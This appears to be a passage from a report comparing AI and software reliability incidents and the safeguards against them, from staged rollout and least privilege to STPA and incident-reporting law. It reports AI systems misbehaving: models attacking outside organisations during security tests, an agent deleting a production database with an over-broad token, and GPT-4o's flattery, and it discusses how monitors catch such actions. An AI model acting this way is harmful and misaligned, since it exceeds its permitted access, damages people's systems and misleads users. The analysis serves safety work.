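| Anthropic's security tests, 2026 | Broken tasks and a matching company name | Test machines open to the internet | Models attacked outside systems | Up to seven months | A review of transcripts |
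| Microsoft, November 2026 | Maintenance at a busy hour | A four-month-old software defect | Failed servers' traffic moved to healthy ones | Not published | A fix and two restarts |

How quickly somebody noticed a failure depended mostly on whether it produced error messages. A rough measure of the damage is the share of the service affected multiplied by the hours the fault ran. Cloudflare lost most of its traffic for three hours, which comes to just under three hours. Claude's routing error affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model for 24 days before it grew worse, which comes to about 4.6 hours (0.008 × 24 days × 24 hours). By this measure, a small fault that produces no error messages can do as much damage as a large outage, although a poor answer does less harm than a page that won't load.

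Collisions and deletions don't fit this measure because the harm is complete within seconds. A safeguard against them has to work before the fault takes effect.

### One change sent everywhere at once

Staged rollout is a relevant safeguard for the Cloudflare, Grok and GPT-4o incidents, and the best evidence for it comes from Cloudflare. In 2025 the company released software in stages but sent configuration changes to every server within seconds, and configuration changes triggered both of its global outages that year. Two outages are a small sample, and Cloudflare hasn't published how many bad software releases the stages caught. Its February 2026 outage also supports staged rollout, because the faulty task deleted customers' address blocks one at a time, so an engineer could stop it after a quarter of them.

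The first stage of a rollout can be small if the fault is easy to recognise. When a fault appears in a fraction f of sessions, about 3/f sessions give a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. Codex's language-switching bug affected up to 0.25 percent of sessions, so 1,200 sessions would probably have included it. GPT-4o's flattery was harder to recognise. It appeared in OpenAI's small trial, but it raised the scores.

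A staged rollout also can't catch a fault that has not yet had any effect. Microsoft's defect caused no trouble from July to November, so a rollout shorter than four months would not have caught it.

Emergencies also push organizations to skip stages. Cloudflare did so in December 2025 while protecting customers from a security hole, and banks and agencies were under similar pressure in November 2026. But a stage can take just ten minutes, and few security patches are too urgent to wait that long. The oversized file crashed Cloudflare's new proxy almost as soon as it arrived, so a ten-minute trial on 1 percent of the servers would have revealed the problem.

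A company also needs a version to go back to. OpenAI had one for GPT-4o and was rid of the flattery within days.

### A wrong reading passed down a chain

In Uber's and Cruise's cars, each part of the software acted correctly on a wrong result from the part before it. Checking the data passed between parts can stop such errors from spreading. Some checks are very simple. A program could have compared Cloudflare's new feature file with the previous one and rejected it if it had suddenly doubled in size. Cloudflare's address-deletion task could have been designed not to run when its filter had no value.

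Experiments with teams of agents support such checks, but only when the checks can block the errors they find. Xie and colleagues put a filter between agents, and it kept a planted falsehood out of most final products. The filter helped very little when it could only detect errors without blocking them.

Checks of this kind fail when they have nothing correct to compare the data with. No format check would have caught Amazon's outdated wiki page or the line in Anthropic's prompts that said there was no internet access. Testers could easily have checked that claim by trying to open a public website from the test machine. Anthropic now requires its testers to verify the isolation before each evaluation.

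A check also takes time, which a tightly coupled system may not have. Uber's one-second delay was itself a check, and what the car did during that second mattered. It could have braked moderately while checking, which would have done little harm if the alarm was false.

### Output that looked valid

Claude's corrupted answers, GPT-4o's flattery and the wrong advice at Meta all arrived in the normal format. The remedy is independent monitoring, and its independence matters. The clearest test is Anthropic's replay of the Mythos 5 run, in which a monitor that could not read the model's explanations flagged far more of the model's actions than one that could. Both monitors used a Claude model, so the improvement came from limiting what the monitor could read, not from using a different reviewer.

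By that standard, OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o was hardly independent, and neither were the agents that reviewed their own messages in the experiment by Xie and colleagues.

Monitoring fails where the signal is weak or where all activity looks alarming, as in a hacking test. Users' complaints are independent but hard to interpret, and Anthropic needed weeks to tell apart the three faults behind them. Monitoring also doesn't prevent the first harm. At Meta it could have shortened the time the data was exposed, but only requiring a second person to approve the access change could have prevented the exposure.

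### Too much access

Least privilege has the strongest evidence of these safeguards because it blocks unauthorized actions whatever the agent intends. If PocketOS's token had covered only web addresses, Railway's system would have rejected the deletion. Tighter permissions would also have stopped Kiro from deleting the environment, if a badly configured role is what allowed it.

Restricting an agent's permissions will not prevent every incident, because some tasks require permission to delete and an agent may find a stronger token that somebody forgot. Irreversible actions therefore need a second barrier, such as confirmation by a person or a delay during which the owner can undo the command. Railway's 48-hour delay would have been enough for PocketOS, but it would not cover a command run inside a database that deletes its contents.

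Separate backups protect against both. They rescued PocketOS, but by luck, because its founder did not know they existed. A backup is separate only if no password or token on the live system can delete it. Staff also need to know how to restore it, and the best way to check is to practice a restore.

### A shared resource overloaded

Waymo's remote staff and Microsoft's gateway servers could both handle ordinary demand. One safeguard is spare capacity, but it is easy to underestimate how much is needed. If servers normally run at 80 percent of their limit and 14 percent of them go offline, the rest reach 93 percent, and a 10 percent rise in traffic then overloads them. Microsoft's answer is to divide the capacity so that a surge in one service can't use up another's share. A company can also reduce demand, as Waymo's update should do by letting its cars send fewer requests in a power cut.

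Recovery can also overload a system. Logins arriving all at once set back both Cloudflare's dashboard and the NSA's network. Staff who have practised a restart are more likely to let users back gradually, as the NSA did by staggering arrivals. The evidence for rehearsal is weaker than for the other safeguards. Cloudflare's staff have practised using their emergency access, but the company has not had to use it in a global outage since. Rehearsals also cover only the failures that someone has anticipated.

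### Leveson's method for finding chains in advance

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed *system-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), a method for finding dangerous chains before an accident. It is based on the idea that an accident can happen even if every part works as intended, so checking each part for defects is not enough.

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person or a program, gives commands to a process, receives feedback from it, and chooses each command based on its picture of the process. Accidents happen when a controller gives a command that is unsafe in the circumstances, often because its picture is wrong. The Cruise accident suits this approach because no sensor or motor had broken down.

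Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is death or injury. One hazard is the car moving while a person is underneath it. Another is the car staying stopped in a traffic lane, where other vehicles may hit it.

The next step is to draw the control structure. The collision software commands the motor and brakes, and the sensors and digital map give it feedback. Remote staff watch the car and can intervene, though slowly. Engineers write the rules, and regulators supervise the company.

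The third step takes each command and asks in what circumstances it would be unsafe. STPA provides four standard ways for a command to go wrong. For the command to pull over after a collision, the answers might be these:

| Way to go wrong | Result |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | The car stays in the lane after a light knock, and another vehicle hits it |
| The software gives it when it should not | The car moves with a person underneath |
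| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The car sets off before the software knows where the person is |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The car keeps going although something is holding it back, or it stops halfway across a lane |

In San Francisco, everything in the second, third and fourth rows happened. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on despite the resistance of the woman's body.

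In the last step, analysts look for reasons a controller might give the unsafe command. The software may record the person as beside the car because it relies on tracking data from before the impact. The sensors may be unable to see under the car. The map may show a safer stopping place that doesn't exist. Remote staff may see the person but have no time to act.

Fixing these faults would take four separate projects, and others would remain. The analysis leads instead to one rule for the whole car. After hitting a person, the car must stay still until new evidence from a sensor or a remote worker shows that the person is clear. Because the car would then block the lane for longer, the engineers also have to decide how it will warn other drivers.

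This demonstration is too easy because the outcome was already known. Before the accident, someone would have had to think of a person under the car. The method helps because a team must ask the same four questions about every command, so it would have had to consider when pulling over is dangerous. But the method gives no probabilities, so it doesn't show which of many scenarios to spend money on first.

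Analysts can't list every command an AI agent might issue, because an agent can type anything, but they can list the commands that the receiving system accepts. Railway's engineers could have asked when their "delete volume" command would be unsafe, and one obvious answer is when the volume holds a live database.

### Do more safeguards mean more accidents?

Perrow and Sagan would object to much of this, because every added safeguard is another part that can interact with the rest of the system. The Microsoft outage supports their argument, and so does Cloudflare's outage of February 2026, which came from the company's own repair programme.

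*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, a 2009 paper by Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, gives the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example of how redundancy, meaning spare parts that take over when others fail, can encourage risk. The shuttle's joints had two rubber seals, and officials approved a launch in cold weather partly because they trusted the spare. The failure of the main seal then led to the failure of the spare.

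Researchers on *high-reliability organisations* reply that some organisations run dangerous technology for decades with very few accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others studied air traffic control and aircraft carriers, and found technical expertise, a high priority on safety and constant attention to small problems. Karl Weick and colleagues later added that such organisations distrust simple explanations and defer to people with experience. Front-line staff may even break a foolish rule in a crisis.

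The two camps argued largely by example, which settled little. Sagan, for instance, collected frightening near misses with nuclear weapons, but these may be evidence either that the world was lucky or that the defences worked.

Leveson and colleagues think both camps misjudged the systems they discussed. Perrow's classification implies that nuclear weapons and aircraft should have more accidents than factories and mines, but chemical plants and mines have been far more dangerous than airliners. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred a system's complexity partly from its accident record, which would make the theory circular. Air traffic control, the optimists' favourite example, doesn't support their view either. It is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and wide gaps between aircraft, so a controller has time to correct a mistake. Engineers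 can choose how tightly to couple a system, though a looser one is often less efficient.

Leveson and colleagues conclude that redundancy is among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, and that removing the hazard is usually better. Removing a hazard may add no complexity. Anthropic replaced an error-prone shortcut with an exact method, OpenAI deleted more than 60 settings from Codex, and a narrower token is no more complicated than a broad one. Perrow's objection is weak against changes like these, but it applies fully to an extra layer of monitors that can themselves block traffic or stop a server.

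The high-reliability research also transfers poorly to AI companies. It lists stable technical processes as a feature of high-reliability organizations, but AI companies replace their main product several times a year. The habits it describes, such as deferring to expertise, are still worth copying. OpenAI's testers had the experience to sense that something was off with GPT-4o, but their managers did not defer to it.

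AI agents may soon become a safeguard of this complicated kind. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses software engineer Boris Tane's proposal that agents respond first to outages and call a person only for problems they can't solve. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, but worries about the case where agents don't recognise that a problem is beyond them and make it worse by trying to fix it. People would then have to understand both the original failure and everything the agents did to it, perhaps while the agents are still making changes. This is a prediction, but Perrow describes a similar situation at Three Mile Island, where the operators' trained response made things worse.

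### Too much to approve

Requiring a person's approval is a weaker safeguard when the system asks for it often. Suppose an agent asks 200 times a working day, and one request in 10,000 would do serious damage. The person then sees one dangerous request every 50 working days on average, and could approve everything unread and be right 99.99 percent of the time. Automation complacency, the tendency to check a system less carefully because it is usually right, is then hard to avoid.

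Approval requests work better if the agent asks only before actions that nobody can undo. If these are one command in 100 and include all the dangerous ones, the person gets two requests a day and has time to read them. One request in 100 is then dangerous, a share 100 times higher than if the agent asked before every command. This requires software that can tell reversible commands from irreversible ones, and at PocketOS neither the agent nor Railway's API made that distinction.

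### What post-mortems leave out

Most of the evidence about these incidents comes from the companies responsible. The main exception is the NTSB's report on Uber, while Cruise paid the law firm that investigated it. First accounts are also unreliable. In July 2026 Anthropic mainly blamed the test environment, but by September it had found fault with its models' judgement. On 20 November the commentator Paul Rosenzweig wrote that Microsoft had blamed its outage on a configuration problem, but the company's full report describes a software defect.

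Even honest authors can misjudge an incident because they know how it ended. Anyone who reads the NTSB's timeline can easily see that the changing labels were dangerous, but before the crash, Uber's cars had made about 50,000 trips along that road without an accident. Hindsight makes the relevant warning stand out from the hundreds that led to nothing, and makes the people who missed it look careless.

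Errors that cause no harm also go unrecorded, which can make a common condition look like a cause. Suppose that 1,000 companies use coding agents, and 900 of them keep a powerful token where an agent could find it. In one year, ten companies lose a database, and nine of those ten kept such a token. The rate of loss is 1% in both groups (nine in 900 and one in 100), but someone who read only the ten post-mortems would probably blame the token.

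Very few companies publish the number of times that nothing went wrong, though Anthropic did when it reported that six of 141,006 test runs had attacked real organisations. We need these figures to test explanations like haste, tiredness or a careless company culture, which have no mechanism to inspect. They matter less for access rights, because we know how a narrower token stops a deletion.

### Who has to report

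A law can make companies report failures they would rather keep quiet. Under Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" AI system must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights.

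The provider must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if somebody has died, and within two days if it affects infrastructure or is a widespread infringement. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could hide the cause.

It is unclear when these duties begin. In July 2026, the EU postponed many of the Act's rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and the incident-reporting duty is in Article 73, which is in Chapter IX. Read literally, the consolidated text in Osborne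 Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has required incident reports since 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that dates the Omnibus does not address are unchanged. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the duty as already applying to AI in some regulated products.

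Latvia's central bank reads the law differently. Its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* applies the December 2027 and August 2028 dates to incident reporting as well. A good argument for this reading is that the article defining "high-risk" is in the postponed part, and until it applies, a company can hardly know whether Article 73 covers its product. Few reports are therefore likely before December 2027, whichever reading is right. The European Commission had also not published its final guidance on Article 73 when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared.

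Even then, Article 73 would miss most of the incidents in the table. Ordinary chatbots and coding agents are not high-risk systems, and cars fall mostly under the EU's separate vehicle rules. The companies behind the most powerful general-purpose models have a different duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. According to the National Law Review, the Omnibus did not delay this duty. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. This rule is the most likely to apply to companies like OpenAI or Anthropic, though it is less clear whether it covers a model that causes harm during a test.

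Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or to warn an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour limit for reports. California's definition depends mostly on injury, death or catastrophic risk, so a malicious package on 15 computers or a deleted database would probably not qualify. Neither law covers a company like Railway, which doesn't train such models.

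No American body now investigates these incidents as the NTSB investigates crashes. The Cyber Safety Review Board used to do this for cyberattacks. Its founders loosely followed the NTSB's example (Greene, *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, 2025). In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" after hackers got into government email accounts. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members, along with those of the department's AI Safety and Security Board, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). The dismissal memo referred to "eliminating the misuse of resources" (SecurityWeek, *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*). The board was then investigating a Chinese intrusion known as Salt Typhoon.

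Rosenzweig (2026) regrets in *Quo iisti CSRB?* that no independent investigator will now establish whether the outages of November 2026 had a common cause. He considers the companies' own explanations possibly accurate but self-serving. He also calls the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) an imperfect mechanism, so it would not have been a complete answer.

Senator Ed Markey proposed a replacement in September 2026. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a five-member board that could summon witnesses and would not assign legal blame. The board would also study near misses, which post-mortems leave out, weaknesses in the AI supply chain, and gaps in federal oversight. Markey argues that companies have little incentive to disclose their own failures, and one recent case supports this. OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used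 by an Australian government agency in June. The company found out in August, and Australia's prime minister said that OpenAI notified his government on 10 September, through a general email inbox.

However, the board would review a successful hack only if an AI agent carried it out and it affected US federal systems or critical infrastructure. It would not review the Australian breach or, going by the published facts, the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests.
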